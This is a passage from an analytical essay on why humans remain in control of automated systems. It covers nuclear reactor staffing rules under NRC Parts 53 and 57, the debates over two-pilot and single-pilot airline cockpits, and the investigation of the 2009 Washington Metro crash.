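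A presidential commission under the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been minor if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. The commission also blamed the operators' training, procedures and control room, as well as the companies and the regulator, which had not acted on a similar valve failure at another plant in 1977. Its findings led mainly to changes in how operators worked, rather than to taking the decision about cooling away from them.

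| Weakness in 1979 | What changed |
|---|---|
| Nobody on shift had the job of stepping back to diagnose the problem | Plants added a shift technical advisor with engineering training |
| Rules on the size of the crew were loose | The NRC set minimum numbers and required a senior operator in the control room |
| Operators often trained on a simulator of a different plant | Plants obtained simulators that copied their own control rooms |
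| Emergency procedures began with identifying the fault | New procedures began with symptoms, such as falling pressure |
| The valve light showed a signal, not the valve's position | Control rooms gained direct indicators and a display of the main safety readings |

Regulations still reflect some of these lessons. Part 53, a set of rules for new reactors that took effect in 2026, requires direct indication of whether relief valves are open or closed, according to *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* in the eCFR, the government's online text of federal regulations.

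The accident didn't lead to the operators' removal, probably mainly because the machines of 1979 could not do all of their work. The automatic systems correctly started the pumps, but they could not find the stuck valve, and the computer that printed the alarms fell more than two hours behind. A person eventually found the leak. Dozens of similar reactors were already running, and it was much quicker to retrain their crews and fix their control panels than to design a machine that could do everything the crews did.

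Engineers eventually reduced reactors' dependence on operators. Some newer large reactors can cool themselves for 72 hours after an accident without anyone acting. These plants still have full control rooms, but an operator's mistake in the first few minutes should matter much less.

### Three operators for twelve reactors

NuScale, an American company, designed a small reactor that sits in a pool of water and cools itself without pumps. It wanted to run up to twelve of them from one control room, which the staffing table did not cover. Twelve reactors in six pairs, each pair with its own control room, would have required at least 30 people per shift.

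NuScale first proposed six operators, then three. To support the smaller number, it put crews in a simulator of the shared control room and gave them difficult scenarios affecting several reactors. It checked whether the crews completed the necessary tasks in time, and assessed their workload and their understanding of the plant's state. The NRC accepted the crew of three and also let NuScale do without a shift technical advisor.

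NuScale's simulator tests are better evidence for the small crew than a count of alarms or tasks, because people had to do the work together and under pressure. But NuScale ran the tests itself, with few crews, and the simulator left out unforeseen faults, a limit that Bainbridge described. No NuScale plant had yet operated. The reactor's design is a stronger argument for the small crew, since the safety analysis did not rely on operators to prevent serious harm in the accidents it had to cover.

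### A reactor that runs unattended

Canada went further and licensed the 20-kilowatt SLOWPOKE-2 research reactor to run unattended in automatic mode. The chain reaction slows as the reactor's water warms, and the designers limited how much it could speed up, so if the control rod came all the way out, the power would rise, heat the water and then fall by itself. Just after shutdown the core gives off about 1.3 kilowatts of heat, less than an electric kettle, and the surrounding pool can absorb it. Trained staff still start the reactor and look after it.

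The size of the hazard can't be the only reason the United States is stricter. The University of New Mexico's teaching reactor is licensed for 5 watts, a four-thousandth of the SLOWPOKE-2's power, yet American rules require a licensed operator at its controls whenever it runs. This is clearly more than safety requires, though it probably costs the university little because an instructor would be with the students anyway.

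### From no licensed operator to a lighter licence

In their 2021 paper, the NRC's staff considered whether a power reactor could also do without licensed operators. They wanted the new rules to allow a company to show that its plant needed no people at all, and they suggested six criteria as examples:

1. The plant would keep radiation within the limits after an accident without any human action.
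2. Its safety would depend on inherent characteristics, such as a chain reaction that slows as it heats up.
3. It would be autonomous enough to stay safe without people. A licensed operator would start it, unless the company could show that the safety analysis covered any mistake an unlicensed person might make.
4. If the plant adjusted its output to suit the electricity grid, its control system could refuse an unsafe request.
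5. Someone else, such as a designated manager, would take over the operators' administrative duties.
6. The NRC's commissioners would have to consider any plan that left out engineering expertise on shift.

The staff also suggested stricter alternatives, such as allowing this only for reactors that produce less than about 10 megawatts of heat, or only during certain kinds of operation. They noted that some research reactors might meet the criteria even though existing rules required them to have licensed operators.

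Part 53 adopted much of this reasoning but not its conclusion. The NRC published the proposed rules, *Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Advanced Reactors*, in October 2024. Their stated aim was a level of safety equivalent to that of existing plants, with more freedom over how to achieve it. The final version took effect on 29 April 2026, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association. Companies can choose these rules instead of the older ones.

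The eCFR's *General staffing, training, personnel qualifications, and human factors requirements* divides plants under Part 53 into two classes. A plant is "interaction-dependent" if its safety in an accident may depend on what people do, and "self-reliant" if its safety has been shown not to depend on this. Self-reliant plants still need licensed operators, but with a less demanding type of licence.

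| | 2021 staff criteria for no licensed operator | Part 53 rules for a self-reliant plant |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents | No reliance on human action | No reliance on human action |
| Starting the reactor | A licensed operator, or proof that the safety analysis covers an unlicensed person's mistakes | A licensed operator |
| Unsafe requests from the grid | The control system can refuse them | An automatic system or a licensed operator can refuse them |
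| Emergency departures from the plant's licence | Another designated person, such as a manager, could authorise them | A licensed operator must approve them first |
| Watching the reactor | No licensed person | Enough licensed operators to monitor it continually |

The rule grants a licence to anybody who holds the job of "generally licensed" operator and has passed the company's training and examinations, under a programme that the NRC has approved. These operators do not apply to the NRC themselves, and they do not face the kind of medical requirement that other reactor operators do. The company sends the NRC a list of their names each year. The NRC estimated that using these operators would save a plant about $2 million compared with using conventionally licensed ones.

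Part 53 lets each company propose its own staffing plan, which the NRC must approve, and sets no fixed number of operators for either class. Operators don't have to be at the plant, and one person may hold a licence for several reactors at separate sites if the same company holds the licences for all of them. The rules therefore allow one person to watch several reactors remotely, but they don't allow a company to remove its operators entirely.

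A plant also cannot easily qualify as self-reliant by being highly automated. One commenter asked the NRC to count digital software among the features that protect a plant from human error. The NRC refused because it wanted those features to be inherent characteristics or specially engineered protections. In its view, the important question was whether safety depended on the operator, not how autonomous the plant was.

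The Nuclear Energy Institute asked that a plant qualify if it needed no human action for a set period, such as 72 hours. The NRC rejected this too. A plant that is safe for three days and then needs someone to refill a tank still depends on that person, so the company has to show that the plant reaches a stable end state by itself.

### The regulator's reasons for keeping someone

The Atomic Energy Act, the 1954 law behind most US nuclear regulation, directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to set uniform conditions for licensing operators. When a commenter suggested that companies could certify their own operators, the NRC replied that the law would not allow it.

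This reason doesn't extend to constant monitoring. The Act defines an operator as anyone who manipulates the controls of a reactor. Anyone who does so therefore needs a licence, but the definition doesn't require someone to be ready at the controls at all times. In 2021 the NRC's staff wrote criteria for a reactor with no licensed operator, so they evidently thought the law left room for one.

The replies explain less directly why someone has to watch a reactor whose safety does not depend on people, but the best clues are the operator's remaining duties. Operators at a self-reliant plant must be able to see the reactor's data, send out maintenance staff and carry out their part of the emergency plan. Under the eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, the company may break a condition of its licence in an emergency if nothing else will protect the public, but only if an operator approves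 first. These duties mean that there must always be someone who can decide and who will answer for the decision, which Part 53 calls "continuity of responsibility".

The NRC's Part 53 also requires every plant to have engineering expertise available to its operators in case they meet an unforeseen situation that their training and procedures don't cover. The NRC traces this requirement to a 1989 policy based on the view that people with technical degrees could use their deeper knowledge to work out the cause of a novel incident. The engineer can be available by telephone. This is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't show that someone must be watching at every moment, because an alarm could call a person when needed, as it does for the engineer on a ship.

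The proposed rules required the shutdown control only for self-reliant plants. A commenter pointed out that designers of the other class might leave it out if their reactors could control the chain reaction without human help, and the NRC extended the requirement to both classes. Every operator must now be able to shut down the reactor immediately from wherever they are working. This gives even a distant operator some effective authority, but at a self-reliant plant it should seldom make much difference to safety.

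Some commenters thought these rules were too lenient, while another thought they were too strict. A commenter from New York State opposed the lighter licence and wanted the new operators to meet medical standards similar to those for other operators. Hybrid Power Technologies, citing the causes of early nuclear accidents, wanted one manager on each shift to have authority over all operations. Another commenter thought full simulator requirements made little sense for people with no safety functions. The NRC rejected all three requests. It thought requiring a shift manager was too restrictive, but it considered training and examinations necessary for anyone who handles a reactor's controls.

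### Microreactors and Part 57

Part 57, which the NRC proposed on 1 May 2026, might go further. It covers microreactors, which may produce from a few kilowatts to tens of megawatts, and other reactors with similar risks. Companies hope to build them in factories and send them to remote towns, military bases and industrial sites. The proposal sets no maximum size, but the NRC's chairman said it was meant for reactors of up to 100 megawatts of electricity, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC introduces microreactor regulatory framework*.

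The NRC's summary *Proposed Part 57* describes provisions for remote monitoring and for remote or autonomous operation. Staffing and qualification requirements would reflect the smaller role operators might have. If safety did not depend on the operator, companies could also propose their own fitness-for-duty programmes, which cover matters such as drug testing and fatigue. The NRC would rely on targeted inspections rather than station a full-time inspector at each plant.

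Regulators may allow a reactor to run autonomously without allowing its human operators to be removed. Even at the highest of the five levels of automation, a person may monitor the machine. If Part 57 keeps a requirement like Part 53's for continual monitoring, a microreactor could run itself for months, but somebody would still have to watch its readings from elsewhere.

A May 2025 executive order required the NRC to create a process for licensing microreactors in large numbers. The NRC's *Licensing Requirements for Microreactors and Other Reactors With Comparable Risk Profiles* (2026) gave the public until 15 June to comment and cited a deadline of 23 November for the final rule. In late October, Hale's *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (2026) described a different rule, on reusing government test data, as the first major change to reactor regulations completed under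 the order. Part 57 was therefore not final by then and does not appear to have become final by early December.

The older rules may also change. In July, the NRC (2026) proposed new requirements for nearly every stage of a nuclear plant's life, including operation.

### How much the law explains

British law leaves more decisions about staffing large reactors to the company than American law does. Condition 12 of the standard British site licence requires suitably qualified people for work that affects safety, and "duly authorised persons" to control and supervise operations where appropriate. The company appoints these people itself, which the NRC believes American law forbids. Britain has no national table of crew sizes, and the company must justify its own staffing levels to the regulator. British power reactors still have control rooms staffed day and night. Large plants can therefore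 keep their operators without the American rules on personal licences and crew sizes, although British regulators would be very unlikely to approve an empty control room.

Saving on wages gives owners of large plants little reason to remove their operators. Suppose keeping a minimum crew of four on duty around the clock takes 20 people at $200,000 each, or $4 million a year. If the plant cost $10 billion and the owner financed it at 7%, the financing costs $700 million a year. The crew adds less than 1% to that, and it would pay for itself by preventing a few days of lost output a year.

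The same crew would be far too expensive for a microreactor. Financing a $50 million microreactor would cost $3.5 million a year, less than the crew's wages. Even a single post, which takes five people to fill around the clock, would cost $1 million a year. But if the person on duty watched ten reactors, the cost would fall to $100,000 a year for each. Removing that last person would then save little more, as with the ferries. This may be why companies fought harder over how many operators they needed, and how much training those operators required, than over whether to have any.

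The size of the worst possible accident explains the operator requirement better than wages do. Canada allows a 20-kilowatt reactor to run unattended, and the NRC relaxes its requirements as the possible harm gets smaller and depends less on human action. Serious reactor accidents are rare, as with the ferry, so experience is a poor guide. Regulators have to judge staffing changes from analysis and simulators, and a mistake could be very damaging.

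Accident size doesn't explain why a plant proven to need no human action must still be constantly monitored. Perhaps the NRC doubts such proofs, which would be reasonable for designs that nobody has yet run for long. Public acceptance may also play a part, since people living near a reactor might object if nobody was watching it. The dispute over Part 53, in which the NRC rejected New York's request for stricter standards, offers little direct evidence of this, though public opinion could have influenced the NRC without appearing in its legal arguments.

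The law is therefore probably the deciding factor only for small reactors, mainly because it prevents owners from moving from remote operation to having no operator. Part 57 could provide a better test. If the final rule lets a microreactor run with nobody assigned to watch it, and its owner assigns someone anyway, the law was not the reason for keeping an operator.

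## Airline cockpits and the burden of proving equal safety

The law sets a minimum crew for airliners, as it does for large reactors, but airline crews have shrunk much further. Around 1950, an airliner crossing an ocean commonly had five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a radio operator, a navigator and a flight engineer. By the end of the 1980s, new airliners needed only the two pilots, and they still do.

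People often cite the burden of proof to explain why airline cockpit crews stopped shrinking at two pilots. Anyone who wants to fly passengers in a large aircraft with one pilot must first show that it is as safe as flying with two. This is hard mainly because no manufacturer has yet shown that a machine can give a pilot the help that a second pilot does.

### From five to two

| Crew member | The job | What took it over |
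|---|---|---|
| Radio operator | Exchanged messages in Morse code | Voice radio that the pilots could use themselves (1940s and 1950s) |
| Navigator | Worked out the aircraft's position from stars and radio signals | Radar that measured speed over the ground, then inertial navigation (1960s and 1970s) |
| Flight engineer | Managed the fuel, engines, electricity and cabin pressure | Systems that regulated themselves, and screens that showed the pilots each fault and what to do (1980s) |

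Inertial navigation took over almost all of the navigator's job. The device measures every acceleration, adds them up to get the aircraft's speed and direction, and adds those up to get its position, all without using stars or radio stations.

The flight engineer was harder to replace because the job included diagnosing faults. Designers simplified the aircraft's systems, automated their routine control and left the remaining decisions to the pilots. Airlines mostly dropped the position when they bought new aircraft. The Boeing 747-400 entered service with two pilots in 1989, while many older 747s kept flight engineers until the planes were taken out of service, much as elevator attendants lasted longest in old buildings.

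### The dispute over the third crew member

Until the mid-1960s, American rules required a flight engineer on airliners heavier than 80,000 pounds. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, then replaced the weight limit with a test of whether the crew could handle the workload. The Douglas DC-9 and the Boeing 737 both entered service with approval to fly with two pilots. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the main US pilots' union, wanted three people in the 737 cockpit and succeeded at some airlines, including United, which kept three until the early 1980s. Other airlines flew the 737 with two.

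A new generation of jets brought the dispute to a crisis. In 1980 the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a longer version of the DC-9, for a crew of two, and the Boeing 757, Boeing 767 and Airbus A310 were in development. ALPA argued that a third person could watch for other aircraft and deal with a failed system while the other two flew. The airlines replied that two-pilot jets had been flying safely for 15 years. The union threatened a national stoppage for March 1981. President Reagan then appointed a three-member task force under John McLucas, a former head of the FAA, and ALPA agreed to accept its findings.

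The task force took evidence from both sides and compared the safety records of jets with two-person and three-person crews. In July 1981 it reported that the safety record of jets with two-person crews was no worse, that the FAA had been right to approve the DC-9-80, and that safety did not justify a third crew member on the new aircraft.

The comparison was imperfect, because the two-person jets were smaller and had simpler systems. But they also flew shorter routes, so they made more take-offs and landings per hour, which are the most dangerous parts of a flight. There was also evidence that an extra person doesn't guarantee extra attention. In 1972 all three crew members of an Eastern Air Lines jet near Miami were so absorbed in a faulty landing-gear light that none noticed the aircraft descending, and 101 people died. Faber (2013), a thesis on the technical obstacles to single-pilot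 airliners, concludes that a larger crew does not in itself make flying safer.

Union bargaining delayed the removal of flight engineers at some airlines but could not stop it. Under union pressure, the Australian airline Ansett ordered its 767s with a flight engineer's station. Every other airline flew the 767 without a flight engineer, so the aircraft didn't need one.

The task force could rely on 15 years of experience with two-pilot jets because of the old weight limit. Douglas had designed the first DC-9 to weigh less than 80,000 pounds, so it qualified for two pilots before anyone had settled whether heavier jets could do without a third. Nobody has a comparable record for large airliners flown by one pilot.

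### Whether an airliner could fly without pilots

A British airliner made the first automatic touchdown with paying passengers in 1965. An aircraft landing automatically usually follows one radio beam that marks the centre of the runway and another that marks the angle of descent, then raises its nose when a radio altimeter shows that the ground is close. The runway needs transmitters for both beams, and the wind limits are usually lower than for a manual landing.

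Newer systems automate more of the flight. In tests that ended in 2020, an Airbus airliner used cameras to taxi by itself and make about 30 automatic take-offs and landings. Garmin sells a system for small aircraft that can choose an airport, fly there and land if the pilot stops responding. In December 2025 it landed a twin-engined King Air in Colorado after the cabin lost pressure, although the two pilots on board were conscious and had chosen to let it finish the flight.

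These demonstrations are too few to show that full automation is feasible. If one automatic landing in ten failed, 30 in a row would still succeed about 4% of the time. Airliners, by comparison, have a fatal accident about once in several million flights.

The harder part of the job is handling flights that don't go to plan. *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) describes several such cases. (An "eMCO" is a flight with one pilot during cruise, and a "SiPO" is a flight with one pilot throughout.) If pilots smell burning but can't see a fire, they may have to switch off part of the electrical system, wait to see whether the smoke clears, and then try another part. If someone broadcasts false satellite signals, the navigation display may show a wrong but plausible position, with no alarm. The loss of Air France 447 in 2009 and the two Boeing 737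 MAX crashes also began with faulty sensor readings.

Diversions require judgement as well. The nearest airport may have a short runway, a strong crosswind or no suitable hospital nearby, and the weather may change before the aircraft arrives. The crew may also have to question or refuse spoken instructions from air traffic controllers.

Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, judged that automation could not yet match a pilot's decisions in emergencies like these. Better software could change that, but someone would still have to prove that it worked in situations its designers had not foreseen. A pilotless airliner is therefore not yet fully feasible, although machines can handle nearly all of a normal flight.

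### Two ways to fly with one pilot

The radio operator, navigator and flight engineer each had a separate task that a machine could take over, but the second pilot mostly duplicates the first. Each pilot can take control if the other falls ill, and each checks the other's decisions. A better autopilot reduces the work of both pilots but does neither of these things.

Manufacturers have proposed two ways to reduce the crew. In the first, one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other sleeps, and both are at the controls for take-off and landing. The European study of this idea assumed shifts of up to 150 minutes. European rules already let one pilot nap in the cockpit for up to 45 minutes while the other flies, so the proposal extends an existing practice.

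In the second, only one pilot is on board from take-off to landing. Near the ground, a machine would have to detect almost instantly that the pilot had collapsed, and then complete the take-off or landing. Rutten and colleagues conclude that the aircraft would need to be able to fly itself, with the pilot there mainly to make decisions in unforeseen situations. An airline would need most of the technology of a pilotless airliner and would still have to pay a pilot.

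A pilot on the ground could replace the second pilot in the cockpit, but the airline would save little if each flight had its own ground pilot. If one ground pilot watched several flights, the airline would depend on a radio link that attackers might jam, and on someone who might have to take charge of an emergency after hours of boredom.

### The European experiments

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned the most detailed study of these proposals. The Dutch aerospace research centre led it, with its German counterpart as a subcontractor. The study included simulator experiments, a survey of pilots and reviews of earlier research.

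In one set of experiments in September 2024, nine crews each faced two emergencies in an Airbus A350 simulator (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025, *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*). The captain left the cockpit to "rest", and about ten minutes later an emergency began. The remaining pilot had to decide when to call the captain back. To allow for grogginess after waking, the returning captain was supposed to only watch and catch up for 15 minutes.

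In the first scenario, a passenger fell ill near Lisbon, seemed to recover and then became critically ill. Bad weather had closed Lisbon airport, but one pilot, still alone, overlooked the closure and chose to divert there. The two pilots found the mistake when they reviewed the decision together, and went to Faro instead. The error would have delayed the flight by only a few minutes, but it shows what cross-checking can catch. In another crew, the returning captain initially chose Lisbon without noticing the closure, so working alone was not the only cause.

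In the second scenario, two of the aircraft's hydraulic systems failed over the Atlantic. The lone pilots rated their mental workload at a median of 7.9 out of 10, compared with 3 in the medical emergency. Individual ratings ran from 0 to 10, so a procedure that suits the typical pilot could still overwhelm some.

In eight of the 18 runs, the pilot flying chose a diversion airport before the captain was back on duty, and in four of those eight the crew later changed the choice. Not all four changes were mistakes, since one crew switched to an airport with a longer runway and better weather. In 11 runs, the returning captain began to help before the 15-minute wait was over. Some pilots called the wait artificial, and a captain would understandably want to help a colleague dealing with a double hydraulic failure.

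These numbers are too small to show how often such errors would happen. The experiment also had no runs in which both pilots stayed in the cockpit throughout, so it can't show that pilots made more mistakes when alone. And the captains had been waiting in a briefing room or a coffee bar, not sleeping.

### Waking up

Sleep inertia is the confusion and slowness people feel after waking. Earlier research suggests it can last up to 35 minutes, and pilots in the survey estimated that theirs lasted 17 minutes on average. In a separate experiment in an Airbus A320 simulator, Rutten and colleagues found that crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not a pilot had just returned from rest. However, few pilots took part, and many said they had trouble working as a team again.

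The resting pilot may not have 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has about 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness to put on an oxygen mask. It is unclear whether a sleeping pilot could wake up, understand the alarm and do that in time. Some aircraft can already descend automatically, but the pilot would still need oxygen on the way down.

The pilot flying may also need the toilet during a 150-minute shift, but would have to stay strapped in throughout. Healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between toilet breaks on average. If the need became urgent, the pilot flying would have to leave the controls to a colleague who might still be half asleep.

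### Noticing that a pilot has collapsed

A pilot can become unable to fly safely, either suddenly or gradually, and a colleague in the next seat usually notices. In a 1971 experiment in which pilots pretended to be subtly incapacitated, their colleagues took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to notice, with an average of 90 seconds. The European study uses that average as the standard for a machine to match, although the result is old and concerns subtle cases, which take longer to spot than a complete collapse.

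According to *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024), no existing device meets the standard for every kind of incapacitation. Eye-tracking cameras can have trouble with sunglasses and changing light. Heart and brain sensors can be uncomfortable, and pilots may refuse to wear them. A system can check for a lack of button presses, but a healthy pilot may press nothing for long stretches of cruise.

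Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. If the pilot collapsed at a random moment, the next check would come seven and a half minutes later on average, five times as long as the colleague in the experiment took. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

Such a delay can happen even with two pilots. In February 2024, the first officer of a Lufthansa flight from Frankfurt to Seville lost consciousness while the captain was in the toilet. The captain could not get back into the cockpit with the normal door code. According to Dubois's *Incapacitated Lufthansa Pilot Alone In The Cockpit, Report Says*, the aircraft flew on autopilot alone for about ten minutes. The first officer recovered enough to open the door, and the captain landed safely in Madrid.

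### What the incapacitation rate means

The European study gives two rates for medical incapacitation. The body of the incapacitation report gives up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours, but its conclusion and the report on single-pilot flights give 0.45 per 10 million. The first is correct. *In-flight Pilot Incapacitation (OGHFA SE)* gives the original American figures as 39 incapacitations between 1993 and 1998, or 0.045 per 100,000 hours, which equals 0.45 per million.

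Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 long-haul aircraft each flew with one pilot at the controls for five hours a day. That would be about 1.8 million single-pilot hours a year.

| Rate used | Cases per million hours | Cases per year in this fleet |
|---|---|---|
| The mistaken figure | 0.045 | 0.08, or one in 12 years |
| US airline records, 1993–98 | 0.45 | 0.8 |
| Estimate for pilots aged 55–64, low | 0.06 | 0.1 |
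| Estimate for pilots aged 55–64, high | 1.04 | 1.9 |
| Pilots' survey | 100 | 180 |

The American rate may be somewhat too high for this purpose. It implies about 87 million hours in six years, close to the total that US airliners flew. Each airliner had at least two pilots, so the rate per pilot would be half as high or less.

The survey's rate is more than 200 times the American one. It comes from pilots' answers about how often they had taken control because a colleague was totally incapacitated. The survey reached pilots partly through their unions, which oppose smaller crews, and a few very high answers pulled up the average. Many pilots also counted sleep as incapacitation, and fatigue was the most common kind they mentioned, in 39% of the usable answers.

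Even if the survey's figures are much too high, they suggest that fatigue is a more common danger than heart attacks. In the A320 experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the single-pilot phase, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep. A monitor that detected only a pilot's total collapse would miss much of the problem.

A second pilot does not always solve the problem either. SKYbrary's *Pilot Incapacitation* describes a flight on which both pilots fell asleep and were out of contact with air traffic control for almost half an hour.

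### How safe is equal?

Medical rules for airline pilots already rely on the second pilot. Under a common rule of thumb, a pilot may keep flying if the risk of incapacitation is no more than 1% a year, or roughly one case per million hours. The rule assumes that a second pilot makes an accident 1,000 times less likely, reducing the risk to about one accident per billion hours. That is also the usual limit for a system failure that could destroy an airliner. Without an alert second pilot, a machine would have to provide most of that 1,000-fold reduction.

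How reliable the machine must be depends on how regulators classify its failure. Rutten and colleagues call a failure to detect incapacitation "major", a category that allows up to one failure per 100,000 hours. Incapacitation is rarer than that, so even a monitor that never worked could meet the limit. Simons et al. (2025) argue that a loss of consciousness during single-pilot cruise might be "catastrophic", because the pilot flying might be unable to wake the other one. The monitor and autopilot together could then fail in only about one in a thousand such cases.

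The study was supposed to quantify these risks. EASA's *Baseline Risk Assessment Framework* divides the crew's work into scenarios, such as a fuel leak or a sick passenger, and assigns each step a probability so that analysts can calculate how often each outcome would occur. The final report describes the scenarios in words but doesn't give those frequencies. It concludes that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety for single-pilot cruise, mainly because of incapacitation, sleep inertia and the loss of cross-checking.

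This conclusion is weaker than a finding that single-pilot cruise is more dangerous. The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they were designing, so the study could not assess how well those systems would work. EASA says the conclusion takes current cockpits as its reference. A manufacturer with a good monitor could still prove its case, but would have to show regulators the evidence.

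The burden of proof also favours the existing arrangement because nobody can collect enough experience with a new one before getting permission to use it. If two-pilot airliners had one fatal accident per 5 million flights, it would take about 15 million single-pilot flights without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that the new arrangement was no worse.

Still, putting the burden of proof on those who want the change is reasonable, because the present arrangement has a very good record and the passengers who would bear the risk have no say in the crew's size. The rule would be unreasonable if it required proof that no manufacturer could supply. EASA's answer is to test the new technology with two pilots first. This would show how often a monitor misses a drowsy pilot or raises a false alarm while a colleague is there to correct it, but it would show less about how well a pilot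 works alone for two hours.

### Germanwings and the risk from a pilot

On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. The co-pilot locked the door, set the autopilot to descend and flew the aircraft into a mountain in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. He had hidden a psychiatric illness from his employer. The captain could not force the door open because airlines had reinforced cockpit doors after the attacks of September 2001.

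The co-pilot was alone in the cockpit at the time of the crash. Supporters of automation can cite the crash as evidence that every pilot, including the second, is a potential danger, but keeping one pilot would not have removed that danger. Leaving one pilot alone for hours on every long flight would create more opportunities for a similar crash. Soon after the crash, EASA recommended that two people stay in the cockpit at all times, though it later let airlines decide after assessing the risks.

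Medical checks are not a strong alternative. The incapacitation report estimates that they miss at least half of pilots' mental health problems, because pilots hide them for fear of losing their licences. An aircraft that could override its pilot would protect passengers better, but it would need to distinguish a suicidal descent from an emergency one. A system that could do that reliably would be a large step towards flying without a pilot.

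### Who wants fewer pilots

Airbus has been the most prominent supporter of single-pilot cruise. It worked with the airline Cathay Pacific on a version for the A350, which the two companies hoped to introduce in 2025. Airbus's stated aims include detecting drowsiness, giving the pilot more help with failures and allowing a safe toilet break.

Pilots' unions oppose both proposals. ALPA's *Aeromedical Concerns with Extended Minimum Crew Operations* (2025) calls for a new way of assessing medical risk before single-pilot cruise begins. Current European rules bar pilots aged 60 or over from flying commercially alone, which would leave airlines with fewer pilots to roster. The unions have jobs to protect, but the European study reached many of the same conclusions about safety.

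EASA consulted manufacturers, airlines and unions, but it was wary of publicity. According to *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Rouwhorst, 2025), the agency asked the researchers to stop updating their website in 2023 and kept the project out of public events. The report describes the subject as very sensitive and increasingly prominent among unions. Public opinion may therefore have influenced how openly the agency discussed smaller crews, but there is little evidence that it changed the technical findings.

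EASA now plans to concentrate on better cockpits for two pilots, but research on smaller crews continues. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, one project was still working in 2025 on systems to take over if a single pilot became incapacitated.

### What airlines would save

According to the European study, single-pilot cruise would save airlines very little and would add costs for equipment and training. This estimate was based on the limits on pilots' working hours staying the same, so an airline that must carry three pilots on a 12-hour flight would still need three, however well one of them could manage alone.

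That assumption removes the main reason for the proposal. The same report describes single-pilot cruise as intended to reduce the number of pilots on long flights. If regulators counted the rest periods and let two pilots work longer, airlines could do without the third pilot.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a pilot costs $250,000 a year and flies 800 hours. Taking one pilot off a 12-hour flight would save $3,750, or $12.50 for each of 300 passengers. An aircraft that made 400 such flights a year would save $1.5 million. Airlines therefore have a strong economic motive to remove a pilot if the limits change, but almost none otherwise.

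In the same example, suppose a crash costs $4 billion, including the value that governments place on 300 lives. The saving would outweigh the expected loss unless the change caused more than one extra crash per 1.07 million flights. If the existing rate is one per 5 million, crashes could become more than five times as frequent before the expected loss exceeded the saving. A cost-benefit rule might allow that increase, but the equal-safety rule would not. The equal-safety rule therefore has a real effect, unlike the staffing rules for large reactors, whose owners would probably keep a crew anyway.

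### Small aircraft and cargo

Regulators already allow some small aircraft to fly with a single pilot. American operators may carry up to nine paying passengers with one pilot and a working autopilot, and several small business jets are approved for one pilot. But Europe requires two pilots for commercial flights in any jet. Rutten and colleagues note that regulators accept a lower level of safety for small aircraft, partly because an accident would kill fewer people.

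Records from the 1980s suggest that a second pilot prevents deaths when the other is incapacitated. American charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation, with 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot landed safely every time. These figures probably exaggerate the difference because they come from accident records, which might omit lone pilots who fell ill but managed to land.

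Cargo flights seem the natural place to start reducing crews on larger aircraft because they carry no passengers, though a crash could still kill people on the ground. In 2018 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that included research on single-pilot cargo aircraft, but Congress dropped the provision after pilots' unions objected. American rules still require two pilots on large cargo jets as well as on airliners.

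Crew rules are looser for smaller cargo aircraft, and many Cessna Caravans already carry parcels with one pilot. In November 2023 the company Reliable Robotics flew a Caravan in California with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised. If regulators approve such flights as a regular service, they could produce the kind of safety record that the DC-9 provided in 1981. That record would be better evidence about automation than about crews, because a Caravan has one engine, much simpler systems than an airliner and no second pilot to replace.

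## Accidents and who is trusted afterwards

An airline would need years of safe flights to prove that a smaller crew is as safe as the current one, but a single bad accident can, within weeks, change who controls a machine. Many people expect whichever caused the accident, the person or the machine, to lose some of its work to the other.

The investigations of five accidents between 2008 and 2019 support only the second half of this expectation. In both accidents where a machine failed first, the machine lost some of its authority. Of the three where a person's mistake stood out, only one was followed by more automation, and the drivers still kept their jobs.

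### Washington Metro, 2009

On 22 June 2009, a Washington Metro train that was driving itself hit a stationary train near Fort Totten station. Nine people died, including the operator of the moving train.

Metro had one automatic system to drive its trains and another to keep them apart. The second sent an electrical signal through each section of track. A train's wheels short-circuited the signal, so the system treated a section as occupied when the signal failed to arrive. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), faulty equipment near Fort Totten was producing a stray signal that resembled the real one, so the section appeared empty even with a train in it.

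For five days, the system had failed to detect almost every train crossing this section. Most were moving fast enough to coast into the next section, where the system detected them again. But one operator did not trust automatic driving to stop correctly at stations and was driving by hand, against Metro's rules. His train entered the section at about 25 mph, although the system allowed 45, and stopped entirely inside it. The system then cleared the train behind to travel at 55 mph, and about 48 seconds later that train hit his. A curve and a fence had hidden the stationary train, and the operator of the moving train pressed the emergency brake too late to stop.

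After the crash, Metro suspended automatic driving. Operators controlled acceleration and braking again, but the system that had failed still set their maximum speed. The investigators noted that the faulty section of track failed to detect trains whether a person or a machine was driving. The suspension therefore did little about the fault. To fix it, Metro had to replace equipment and monitor it better. In *Some US transit systems weigh whether to run trains without a human* (McMurray, 2026), Metro's chief executive says the crash had nothing to do with automatic driving but "paralyzed" plans for further automation for many years.

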